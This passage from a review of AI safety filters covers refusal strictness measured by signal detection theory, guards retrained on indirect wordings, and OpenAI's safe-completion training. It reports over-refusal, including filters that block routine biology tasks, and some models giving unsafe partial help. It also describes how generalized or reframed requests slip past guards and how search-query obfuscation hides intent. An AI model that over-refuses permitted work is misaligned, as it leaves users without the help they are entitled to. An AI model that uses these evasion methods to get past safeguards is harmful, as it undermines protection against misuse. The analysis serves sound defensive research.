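Guard developers have also adopted matched examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual guard whose source data include 155,769 harmless "twins" of harmful examples, with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent. Each twin takes the perspective of a defender or a scholar and ends with a statement that the content must not give operational detail. If those features remain in the guard's training text, Karne's results suggest that the guard could learn them as shortcuts too, and label text "safe" because it contains them.

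### Stricter, or better at telling requests apart

A filter that starts to refuse more harmful requests may have become better at recognizing them, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates the two. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals. They calculate two numbers from the share of harmful requests a model refuses, H, and the share of harmless ones it refuses, FA:

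d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The value d′ measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, and c measures its bias toward answering, so a lower c means a stricter model.

Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Its d′ is 2 and its c is 0. If it then refuses 98% of the harmful requests but also 50% of the harmless ones, c falls to about −1 while d′ stays at about 2, so the model has become stricter but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If it instead refuses 98% of the harmful requests and still only 16% of the harmless ones, d′ rises to about 3.

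Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts on eight themes, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification. Each theme had a vague version, an explicit version, and one with added instructions for what to do when in doubt. They tested ten open models with each prompt on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest, and tested three commercial models on far fewer requests.

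The prompts mostly changed how strict the models were. Average c was 0.30 with the prompts that emphasized refusing and 0.55 with those that emphasized answering, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. Average d′ differed much less, for example 2.46 with the answering prompts and 2.25 with those that emphasized evidence. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but had no significant effect on d′. A company that adds a firmer safety instruction should therefore expect its model to refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

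Differences between models were much larger. Among the ten open models, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. Gemma-4-31B, the model that answered more than half of Karne's indirect requests, scored highest. A high d′ on mostly plain wording evidently does not guarantee good judgement on indirect wording. The commercial models' scores are a poor guide because each is based on only 28 to 30 requests. The labels are also imperfect, since a human rater agreed with the automatic ones on only 72 of 105 responses.

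The formulas can also be applied to Karne's guard, using its recall on the indirect requests that Gemma answered and its false alarms on indirect harmless ones. The original guard has a d′ of about 1.8. Training on harmful requests in three wordings raises it to 3.0, and adding the harmless rewrites raises it to 3.5. Meanwhile, c falls from 1.6 to −0.5, then rises to 0.5. The harmful rewrites made the guard better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones but also much stricter, and the harmless rewrites undid about half of the added strictness. These values are approximate because the formulas assume that scores for both kinds of request follow normal curves of equal width.

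Even with its threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, the original guard catches only 68% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. The final retrained guard (last row of the second table) catches 88% of them while flagging 1% of ordinary prompts, so greater strictness can't explain the gain.

The retrained guard's advantage is much smaller on the unseen benchmarks. The original guard catches 53% of those requests when it flags 2% of ordinary prompts, and the final retrained guard catches about the same share when it flags 1%. On XSTest prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words, the original guard flags 1.6% and the retrained guard flags 4.8%. So on material unlike its training data, retraining roughly halves the false alarms on ordinary traffic but triples them on harmless requests with alarming words. That could still be a good trade for a provider, since most traffic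 is ordinary.

Comparisons across many models can also confuse refusing more often with being better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, which suggests that safer models also refuse more harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of both kinds of prompt, so a model that refuses a lot scores high on both. Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful output, which a model can avoid by giving a safe answer instead of refusing. With only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

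In the second study, the tradeoff varied between models. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata, a Hindi model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones.

Over-refusal can also be reduced without retraining. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compare the words a model is likely to produce with and without an extreme safety instruction, and use the difference to adjust how readily it refuses. Refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests fell by 10.35% on average across five datasets, while refusals of malicious requests rose by 0.13%. Simply making the model stricter or more lenient would have moved both in the same direction.

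Measuring such changes requires test requests that are neither too easy nor too hard. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, look for requests that a given model handles correctly about half the time, because requests it always or never gets right reveal little about its limit. They score models separately on refusing harmful requests and on avoiding over-refusal, so a model that has only become stricter should score higher on the first and lower on the second.

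### What the repair leaves untested

Karne's training and held-out requests are all single messages in English. Five of the unseen sets are translations, but they count only towards an average, so little can be concluded about any one language. The experiment doesn't test whether a guard trained on single messages would recognize an aim that emerges over a long conversation. Karne retrained two text guards but no probes, so it is also unknown whether the method would work on monitors that read a model's activations.

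No one tried to get past the retrained guards by changing a request after seeing it blocked. The closest evidence comes from three unseen sets of requests, most of them written to defeat safety measures. The original Qwen3Guard caught 68% of these, the guard trained on both kinds of rewrite caught 69%, and the final version caught 74%. Those requests were written before the retrained guards existed, so the results can't show how well the guards would catch requests from someone who was studying them.

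Every request in Karne's training data has one correct label, which the guard learns to find despite the wording. But the correct label for a truly ambiguous, dual-use request depends on who sent it. Including such a request under both labels would teach the guard only that its wording does not determine the label.

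## OpenAI's change from judging the request to judging the answer

A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to decide whether an ambiguous request is harmful, and a small change in wording can reverse its decision. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two questions they put to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Both questions request the same technical figures for setting off a firework charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise, but gave a one-sentence refusal to the other, which opens with how to set off the charge.

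In its written reasoning, the model treated the neutral question as a design calculation. It treated the other as a request for help with an explosive device and cited OpenAI's policy against that. Yuan and colleagues label the second wording malicious, yet neither question mentions a target or a wish to hurt anyone. The person asking could be preparing a July 4th display, doing a school project or building a bomb. Karne later measured the same effect in Gemma across hundreds of requests.

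OpenAI's remedy, which it calls safe-completion training, is to judge the answer instead of the request. If the answer leaves out the dangerous figures, it matters much less whether the model guesses the user's purpose correctly. OpenAI built the method into the GPT-5 models in August 2025. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the neutral fireworks question, it withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. They don't report its answer to the other wording, so the example doesn't show whether GPT-5 treats the two wordings alike.

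### Rewarding a safe answer that still helps

The training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the written safety policy on that subject, and the model reasons about the policy before it answers. A second model discards unsafe answers. The model in training then learns from the remaining examples to produce the same reasoning and answers from the request alone.

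OpenAI trained o3 in a similar way, but with examples that taught it only to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training teaches a model three responses. The model answers a harmless request directly. If the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it, the model gives general guidance without the operational detail, which is a "safe completion" in the narrow sense. If it can't safely help even in part, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

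The second stage is reinforcement learning. Under refusal training, the reward depended on whether the model had refused correctly. The new reward multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer that fully complies with the policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked or helps in another way, such as by explaining a refusal and offering a good alternative.

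The scores below are invented. They are for a request whose full answer would contain dangerous detail.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Safe general overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Fuller overview with a borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, a clearly unsafe answer earns nothing for being helpful. If OpenAI added them instead, the full harmful answer would earn 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. The bare refusal also earns little under multiplication, so the model can earn more by finding something useful that it can safely provide.

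The last row shows that a product of two scores is not a strict constraint, although Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximizing helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". With these numbers, the model gets a higher reward for including the borderline detail than for leaving it out. How often this happens in practice depends on how sharply the safety score falls for small violations, for which Yuan and colleagues give no figures.

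The reward doesn't require anyone to classify the user's intent. However, the models that assign the two scores receive the request as well as the answer, so the request's wording could still affect the scores.

### General answers that the policy allows

Under OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing, the model refused requests that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that looked too much like such requests. The test under the newer policy is whether the answer would amount to "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive personal data and ideas for wrongdoing can all count. The policy rules out highly actionable or targeted help and allows more general information. For example, a user who asks which strategies work best for car thieves may get a broad overview of commonly known methods.

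Under this standard, a model that answers a generalized request is often doing what OpenAI intended. A tester who counts that answer as a successful evasion is measuring disagreement with the policy, not a failure of the filter. Generalizing a request also makes the answer less specific, a loss that researchers have measured in web search.

An indirect request is still a request for the specific details, and the policy should withhold those details however the request is worded. Safe-completion training therefore targets the weakness Karne found.

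Stated intent still matters under the policy. If a user clearly says they want to do harm, such as blowing up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others. A user can avoid that refusal by not mentioning the plan, so the answer still depends on how explicit the user is. But they should then get only the overview that OpenAI considers safe to give anyone, which is much less than o3 revealed in the fireworks case. The rule rarely affects legitimate users, since few of them say they plan to hurt someone.

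### What OpenAI's comparisons found

Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. The two models had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. The researchers also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those products also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the first comparison is better evidence of the effect of the safety training.

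The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymized ChatGPT traffic. About two-thirds concerned illicit activity, and the rest hate, sexual content or sensitive information. An automatic grader labeled each prompt benign, dual-use or malicious, counting it as malicious if it stated or strongly implied a harmful aim. Each model answered every prompt four times. Automatic graders marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

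| Intent of the prompt | Matched models: safety | Matched models: helpfulness | GPT-5 compared with o3: safety | GPT-5 compared with o3: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 percentage points higher | Higher |

The matched models' most important result is on dual-use prompts, where the purpose of the request is unclear. Safe-completion training made the model safer on these prompts without making its safe answers less helpful. The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts means less than its size suggests, because a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3. A model that adds advice or an alternative to its refusals therefore gains a point or two without giving the user any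 more of what they asked for.

On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the matched model with safe-completion training was slightly less safe than the one with refusal training. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, because the model's unsafe answers were generally less harmful. A separate grader, which was not given the policy, rated the severity of every unsafe answer. In both comparisons, the model with safe-completion training had fewer failures of moderate or high severity.

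The results for biology were more mixed. Yuan and colleagues used 620 prompts. For most of them, a fully detailed answer could help someone cause biological harm, while some were harmless and only sounded dangerous. The matched models were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful. GPT-5 was both much safer and more helpful than o3. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

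The matched pair therefore gives no reason to credit safe-completion training with GPT-5's greater safety in biology. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method suits stronger models better. The results are consistent with that, but they could also be due to any of the other differences between o3 and GPT-5.

A broader objection is that OpenAI trained the models to satisfy a grader that applies the company's policy, then tested them with graders that apply the same policy. A model could learn to meet OpenAI's standard without becoming safer by any other standard.

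The human ratings partly answer this. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgement.

| | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer (ties excluded from both) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
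| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

Safe-completion training also reduced the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, by a third in the matched pair. From o3 to GPT-5, that share fell by half. So the gains do not depend entirely on OpenAI's definition of safety, though the improvement in safety is modest and much smaller than the improvement in helpfulness.

OpenAI still chose the prompts and recruited the reviewers for their record on general knowledge work. Such reviewers can recognize advice on fraud or theft, but they may not notice the one detail that makes a technical answer dangerous. They also judged one answer at a time, as the automatic graders did, so neither test would detect harm that comes from combining several acceptable answers.

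### When a general answer is still unsafe

The "meaningful facilitation" standard depends on separating general from actionable information, and reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 models handle this distinction. They wrote 115 prompt sets with the help of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

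Models often responded to dual-use prompts with a high-level answer on the original topic, and the grader judged 58% of those answers unsafe. Other answers first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task. The grader judged only 19% of these unsafe. Suppose someone asks how people get past the security tags in clothes shops. A high-level answer might outline the weak points of each kind of tag, which would show a thief where to start even though it contains no instructions. A reframed answer might help a shop owner choose and test tags.

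The result from Uppaal and colleagues shows that an answer can be general and still be unsafe, but it doesn't prove that the high-level style is at fault. The grader judged 52% of direct answers unsafe, slightly less than the share of high-level ones, and leaving out detail can hardly make an answer more dangerous. More likely, models give high-level answers to the riskier requests and answer the milder ones directly. The same kind of selection could account for part of the gap between 58% and 19%, because the researchers did not have the models answer the same prompt in each style.

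The grader was also least reliable on dual-use prompts. Its harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed from the average human score by 0.78, compared with about 0.2 for benign and malicious prompts. The human annotators disagreed most about dual-use prompts too, with one annotator's score differing from the average of the others by 0.56, about twice as much as on the other two kinds. Some of the uncertainty therefore comes from the question itself, so a better grader would not remove it.

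Uppaal and colleagues scored 20 models on a measure very similar to OpenAI's reward. They multiplied helpfulness by safety, which was either 0 or 1. GPT-5.4, which had safe-completion training, did best. On dual-use prompts it scored 0.63, compared with an average of 0.48 for all the models. It may have had an advantage because it also wrote the prompts.

Wording still affected the results. Each dual-use prompt had five wordings, and on average models answered all five safely for 53% of prompts, all five unsafely for 21%, and some safely and others unsafely for 25%. For GPT-5.4, the gap between the best and worst scores for a prompt averaged 0.27, but only 0.08 when Uppaal and colleagues counted just the safe answers. Most of its variation therefore came from wordings that led to unsafe answers, the kind of inconsistency the fireworks example was meant to illustrate.

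The cause of unsafe answers may have changed, however. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked that model what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models chose an unrestricted answer, so they had failed to recognize the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had originally given unsafe detail. It could recognize a risky request but did not always limit its answer accordingly. Better detection of intent would do little to fix this, but a guard that reads the answer might catch the unsafe detail.

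Partial answers also make refusal rates a poor measure of safety. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) tested 18 leading models on biology research prompts and found that nine hedged on dual-use prompts but still helped. Counting refusals doesn't distinguish these answers from full compliance. Hedging doesn't make an answer safe either, because a model can attach a warning to dangerous instructions.

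### How OpenAI uses the method in 2026

OpenAI has kept the method and extended it to agents, which can cause harm through their actions without writing anything harmful. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, its main measure on difficult prompts is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break the safety policies. The tests leave out the surrounding classifiers, so they measure the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for the GPT-6.1 Terra model, also has sections on safe completions in chat and by agents. In jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6, which used prompts designed to defeat the model's safety training, OpenAI also scored answers by whether they meaningfully facilitated harm.

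According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, so it isn't simply stricter. But OpenAI ran these tests itself and used its own policies to decide which answers were acceptable.

Whether an answer is acceptable now depends partly on the user. When OpenAI believes someone is under 18, the model applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous activities. Both these limits and the stricter treatment of high-risk accounts use information that a single request may not contain.

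For the most dangerous subjects, OpenAI still relies heavily on refusal. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its next major release, GPT-6.2, was initially less resistant to jailbreaks. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests.

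The classifiers around a model can also refuse requests that the model would answer. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes an experiment in which GPT-5.5 had to judge whether biology tasks were acceptable. In one setup, 60% of the routine tasks ended in a refusal, and two-thirds of those refusals came from the provider's filter rather than the model. Many of the tasks contained words such as "pathogen", which may have triggered the filter. Presenting the tasks as a biosecurity assessment may also have increased the number of refusals. Even so, a scientist using such a service can run into a filter that reacts to vocabulary, however carefully OpenAI has trained the model to judge its own answers.

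SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, has examined several OpenAI models before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. If GPT-5.6 Sol gave harmless partial answers to some of the 34% it did not refuse, a count of refusals would make it look less safe than it was.

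A provider can sometimes refuse more dangerous requests without inconveniencing legitimate users. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that after Google added blocks outside the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts and still answered as many of the permitted ones. SecureBio concludes that a clearer definition of dangerous knowledge could probably ease the trade-off between refusing too little and too much. A provider with such a definition has less need for partial answers.

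SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how a partial answer can be unsafe. An early variant of the model, tested without its biology classifiers, refused only 2.1% of requests for help with a hazardous task. Earlier pre-release models tested in the same way had refused all of them. In some cases the variant replaced the dangerous material in the request with something harmless but still helped with the method. Uppaal and colleagues had found this kind of reframing to be the safest way to answer a dual-use request. Here, however, the method itself was hazardous, and SecureBio warned that a user could apply it to harmful material.

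After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request on the task, even without the classifiers. The versions with full production safeguards had always refused these requests. Safe-completion training may not have caused the problem, since GPT-6 Astra had refused the same task every time. But OpenAI fixed it by making the model refuse completely, which safe-completion models are trained to do only when even partial help would be unsafe.

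## Replacing a private search query with more general ones

Some people want to use a search engine without revealing what they are looking for, so researchers have measured how much utility a request loses when it is generalized. *A query scrambler for search privacy on the internet* (Arampatzis, Efraimidis and Drosatos, 2012) proposes a method called query scrambling. The sensitive query stays on the searcher's computer, which sends the engine several broader queries instead and then uses the sensitive query to pick out the relevant pages from the results.

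For example, someone who wants to read about herpes might send "infectious disease" and "health problem". The engine's records would contain nothing about herpes, and the searcher could plausibly deny having looked for it. Decoy queries don't offer this protection, because the real query is still sent with them. Hiding the searcher's name may not be enough either. In 2006, AOL published about 21 million searches with each user identified only by a number, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches alone.

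The method works the same way whatever the searcher's reasons. Arampatzis and his co-authors acknowledged that some of the private queries they collected might reflect malicious intentions, but they did not try to separate those out.

### Measuring how general a query is

The 2012 version used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that "gun" comes under "weapon". The program replaced the nouns and verbs in a query with broader terms, then scored each new query's similarity to the original. This score is hard for users to interpret, since few people could say how much a query with a similarity of 0.8 reveals about the original.

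In 2015, the same three researchers published a statistical version with a simpler measure. The generality of a query is the share of all documents that match it:

g = documents that match the query / documents in the collection

Suppose a collection has 50 million pages, of which 10,000 match "herpes" and 200,000 match "infectious disease". The generality of "herpes" is 0.0002 and that of "infectious disease" is 0.004, so "infectious disease" is 20 times as general. A user can require every replacement to be, for example, at least four times as general as the private query, or set a fixed minimum generality for all replacements. Only the search engine has the true counts, so the program estimates them from a sample of a few thousand pages.

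The method has two ways of counting pages for a query of several words. In the researchers' example, "big bad wolf", the looser variant counts only the pages that contain all three words, most of which are about the fairy tale. The stricter variant counts every page that contains the rarest word, which here means all pages about wolves. Under the stricter variant, a replacement must be more general than "wolf", which gives better privacy but makes the fairy tale harder to find.

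The measure assumes that a query matching more pages reveals less about the person who sent it. That is often reasonable, since "infectious disease" leaves many more possibilities open than "herpes". But what an observer learns depends on who sends the query and why, which the number of matching pages doesn't capture. "Chemotherapy side effects" may match a huge number of pages, yet many people who search for it probably have cancer or know someone who does. For the query "gun racks", the researchers themselves questioned whether "weapon support" gives away less than "gun light" or "gun", and concluded that the user should decide.

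### What the broader queries found

To test both versions, the researchers used 95 queries that four people had picked from real search logs because the searcher might have wanted privacy. The searches covered 50 million English web pages. For each private query, the target was the 50 pages that the engine would have ranked highest for the query itself. The researchers counted how many of those pages appeared among the first 1,000 results of any replacement.

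The WordNet version did best at its lightest privacy setting, where it found an average of 12.7 of the 50 target pages. When the program used the private query to rank the thousands of pages it had collected, only seven or eight target pages made the final top 50. At the strongest privacy setting, it could produce replacements for only 58 of the 95 queries.

One problem was that words with related meanings do not always appear on the same pages. A page about gun racks is unlikely to contain the phrase "weapon support", and none of the WordNet replacements for "gun racks" retrieved any target pages.

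The replacements also tended to find the same target pages as each other. The researchers had estimated how many queries a complete search would need, using a standard problem in probability about collecting a full set of coupons. If each find is a random one of the 50 target pages, the expected number of finds before all 50 have turned up is

50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 225

If each replacement finds five pages, that takes about 45 replacements. The first ten would find about 32 of the pages, and most of the rest would be needed to find the last few. In the experiment, the program usually found fewer pages than this calculation predicts, because the finds were not independent.

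The 2015 version chose replacements from words that occurred together in the sampled pages. With ten replacements that only had to be more general than the private query, it found 31.1 target pages under the looser count and 21.2 under the stricter one. The comparison with 12.7 is approximate because the two versions define their privacy settings differently.

These numbers fell quickly as the required generality increased. Under the stricter variant, each doubling roughly halved the number of target pages found. Sending more queries helped, but at high privacy settings, five times as many queries found only about twice as many pages. The table applies both patterns to an invented query that matches 10,000 pages, starting from 20 target pages found.

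| Generality compared with the private query | Pages that match each replacement | Target pages found by 10 replacements | Replacements needed to find 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 times | 20,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 times | 40,000 | 5 | 250 |
| 8 times | 80,000 | 2.5 | 1,250 |

The last column is extrapolated, because the researchers tested at most 50 replacements per query. They too expected that finding nearly all the target pages at high privacy settings could take hundreds or thousands of replacements.

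One likely reason for the halving is that the engine returned only the first 1,000 results. If the 50 target pages are spread evenly among 20,000 matching pages, the first 1,000 contain 2.5 of them on average. If there are 40,000 matching pages, the first 1,000 contain 1.25.

A small trial on Google gave better results. For most of 12 private queries, 50 replacements found nine or ten of Google's top ten pages. But the trial used the lightest privacy setting, under which a replacement did not have to be more general. It was also slow, taking six weeks to collect sample pages and then a week for about 30 volunteers to submit the queries.

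### Whether the replacements protect the searcher

Counting retrieved pages does not measure how well the method hides the query. In 2015, the researchers asked 30 engineering students to imagine that ten of the private queries were their own, and to mark any replacement that would expose them. At the strictest settings, the students considered between 88.5% and 99.2% of the replacements safe. Replacements about two to four times as general as the private query best balanced safety and retrieval. However, the students often disagreed about which replacements were safe, and they were giving opinions rather than trying to work out a stranger's private query.

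The researchers also warned that their method depends on keeping the replacements apart. Someone who knows how the method works and can link all or many of the replacements from one search might be able to work out the original query. In *Query Obfuscation for Information Retrieval through Differential Privacy*, Faggioli and Ferro use the example of splitting "throat cancer" into "neck" and "tumour" to explain how such methods work, but it also illustrates this risk. Either word alone could mean many things, but anyone who sees both can make a good guess at the original.

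In *Measuring Actual Privacy of Obfuscated Queries in Information Retrieval* (2025), De Faveri, Faggioli and Ferro test how well a search engine could make such guesses. They assume an engine that answers queries properly but also tries to learn about its users. It receives all the replacements for one private query and has a log of past searches. A language model turns each replacement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the engine averages these lists. It then ranks every query in its log by how close the query's meaning is to that average. If the private query ranks near the top, the replacements have failed to hide it.

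Their example replaces the query "how cancer grows" with "how myeloma grows", "how disease spreads" and "how melanoma evolves". None of the replacements uses the word "cancer", but together they clearly point to tumours. Only "how disease spreads" is broader than the original. The other two are narrower, because myeloma and melanoma are particular cancers, so the example is better evidence about the danger of linking queries than about generalizing them.

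De Faveri and colleagues measured risk for three kinds of attacker. A "lazy" attacker makes a single guess, so the risk is how often the private query ranks first. An "active" one checks the top ten. A "motivated" one goes down the list until it finds the query, and the risk is 1 divided by the query's rank, averaged over all queries. They measured utility with nDCG@10, a standard score from 0 to 1 that is high when the most relevant documents come near the top of the first ten results.

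They then plotted each method on a graph with risk on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis. In the cancer example, sending "how cancer grows" unchanged belongs in the top right corner, because it gives the searcher full utility but reveals the whole query to the engine. Sending random words belongs in the bottom left, because it reveals nothing about the query and retrieves no useful results. The ideal replacements would be in the top left, retrieving good articles on how cancer grows without revealing the topic. The three replacements above would probably retrieve useful articles but also carry a high risk. Risk equals utility along the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

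### Generalizing compared with other methods

The experiments used three public sets of 43, 54 and 249 test queries. De Faveri and colleagues generated 50 replacements for each query at each privacy setting. The engine's log contained 750,000 queries from the AOL release, plus the original test queries.

The WordNet method lay close to the diagonal for all three attackers. Fröbe, Schmidt and Hagen derived another method from the 2015 statistical version, and it lay much nearer the bottom left. This method removes any candidate that contains a word from the private query, or a synonym, broader term or narrower term for one. The engine could rarely guess the private query, but the searcher lost more than 60% of the retrieval quality.

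Some methods that do not aim to generalize did better. Word perturbation places each word of a query on a map of meanings, moves the point by a random amount, and replaces the word with one near the new point. A privacy setting controls how far the point tends to move. De Faveri and colleagues summarized each method by drawing a curve through its results at different settings and measuring the area between the curve and the diagonal:

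score = 2 × (area above the diagonal − area below it)

The score runs from −1 to 1. All four word-perturbation methods scored above zero against every attacker on every set of queries, so on this scale they tended to keep more utility than they added in risk. Against the lazy attacker, they scored between 0.28 and 0.43 on the two smaller sets and about 0.2 on the largest. Two methods that pick replacement words directly, with nearby words more likely, scored about −0.25 on the smaller sets.

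Faggioli and Ferro earlier compared one form of word perturbation with the WordNet method. They measured how similar the replacements were in meaning to the original query and scored the results after reranking. Lower similarity suggests better privacy.

| Test | Method | Similarity to the original query | Retrieval quality (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 249 queries, keyword search | WordNet | 0.49 | 0.410 |
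| 249 queries, keyword search | Word perturbation | 0.38 | 0.416 |
| 43 queries, neural search | WordNet | 0.51 | 0.607 |
| 43 queries, neural search | Word perturbation | 0.22 | 0.604 |

At the chosen setting, word perturbation retrieved equally good results with replacements less like the original query. But the results depended heavily on the setting. At the weakest privacy setting in Faggioli and Ferro's experiment, two of the perturbation methods returned almost the original query, sharing more than 97% of its words on average. At the strongest, the replacements had almost nothing to do with the query and retrieved almost nothing relevant.

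The WordNet method is also an imperfect test of generalization, because the version these later researchers used substitutes synonyms as well as broader terms and left between a fifth and a third of the words unchanged on average. An engine could recognize a query from its synonyms and unchanged words, so a method that used only broader terms might be less risky and less useful.

### Reading a score of zero

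The WordNet method scored exactly 0.000 in all nine comparisons, mostly because of how the score works. The method has only a few settings, and all of them produced nearly the same risk and utility. Its results therefore fall almost on a single point on the plane, and a point encloses no area. The score would be zero wherever that point lay, even in the ideal top left corner, so it doesn't prove that the method's benefits and drawbacks cancel out.

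Fröbe's method scored between 0.000 and 0.002 for the same reason. De Faveri and colleagues take its slightly positive scores as a sign that guessing the original query is impractical, but the method's low risk on the plane is better evidence of that. Similarly, the evidence on the WordNet method is the position of its results near the diagonal, whatever its score.

Even the diagonal is not a true break-even line, because risk and utility use different units. A search engine rarely returns a perfect list, even when it receives the original query. Unaltered queries scored 0.672 for retrieval quality on the set of 54 queries in *Privacy Preserving Information Retrieval* (De Faveri, Faggioli and colleagues, 2026). A method that preserved all of that quality and reduced the engine's chance of guessing the query to 67% would lie on the diagonal, even though it gave the searcher some privacy with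 no loss of retrieval quality.

The same 2026 experiment suggests that generalizing a query now harms search results less than it did a decade ago. With modern neural search and reranking, the WordNet method scored 0.590, a loss of about 12%, and Fröbe's method scored 0.153, a loss of 77%. Neural search matches meanings as well as exact words, so a broader term can still lead to the right documents. But the older experiments used a stricter measure. They counted how many of the original query's top 50 pages came back, while the newer score counts any relevant document near the top.

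Users may trust altered queries more than they should. In a survey of 63 people for the 2026 paper, the share who would let a search engine keep their queries indefinitely was about 21 percentage points higher for altered queries than for original ones. If the search engine can infer the original query from the altered ones, keeping them longer gives it more time to do so.

### How far the results apply to AI filters

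The retrieval figures probably understate what someone would lose by generalizing a request to an AI model. In web search, the specific page already exists, and a broad query can return it among hundreds of others. The searcher's computer then uses the original query to find it. A model that receives a broad request may write only a broad answer, and the user can't recover missing details by sorting through it. The figures apply better to an AI tool that returns a long list of documents, because it is more like a search engine.

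The experiments are a model for testing AI filters because they measure the loss of utility as well as the protection. Measuring both matters where a provider's policy allows broad answers, as OpenAI's does.

The inference test is harder to apply to a guard. De Faveri and colleagues put every original query into the engine's log, so the correct answer was always on the list. They argue that this is realistic unless the query is very rare, since someone else has probably searched for the same thing. A guard has no such list, and an unusual harmful request may match nothing it has seen before. But the guard only has to judge whether the request's purpose is harmful, which may be easier than picking the exact query from 750,000.

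The engine also had 50 replacements, already grouped as belonging to the same search, while a guard that reads one request at a time has only one. Stateful monitoring is closer to the test, but a monitor would first have to identify which of a user's requests belong together. Prompts may offset some of this difficulty. An information-retrieval researcher interviewed for the 2026 paper pointed out that people reveal more detail in prompts to generative AI than in short keyword searches, so a prompt with a generalized question could still contain other clues to its purpose.

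The test also doesn't measure false alarms, because every set of replacements concealed a private query and the engine faced no penalty for wrong guesses. Most people who ask an AI model how disease spreads aren't hiding a narrower question. To learn whether a monitor could use this kind of inference, researchers would also have to test it on ordinary broad requests and count how often it wrongly inferred a harmful purpose.

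## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts

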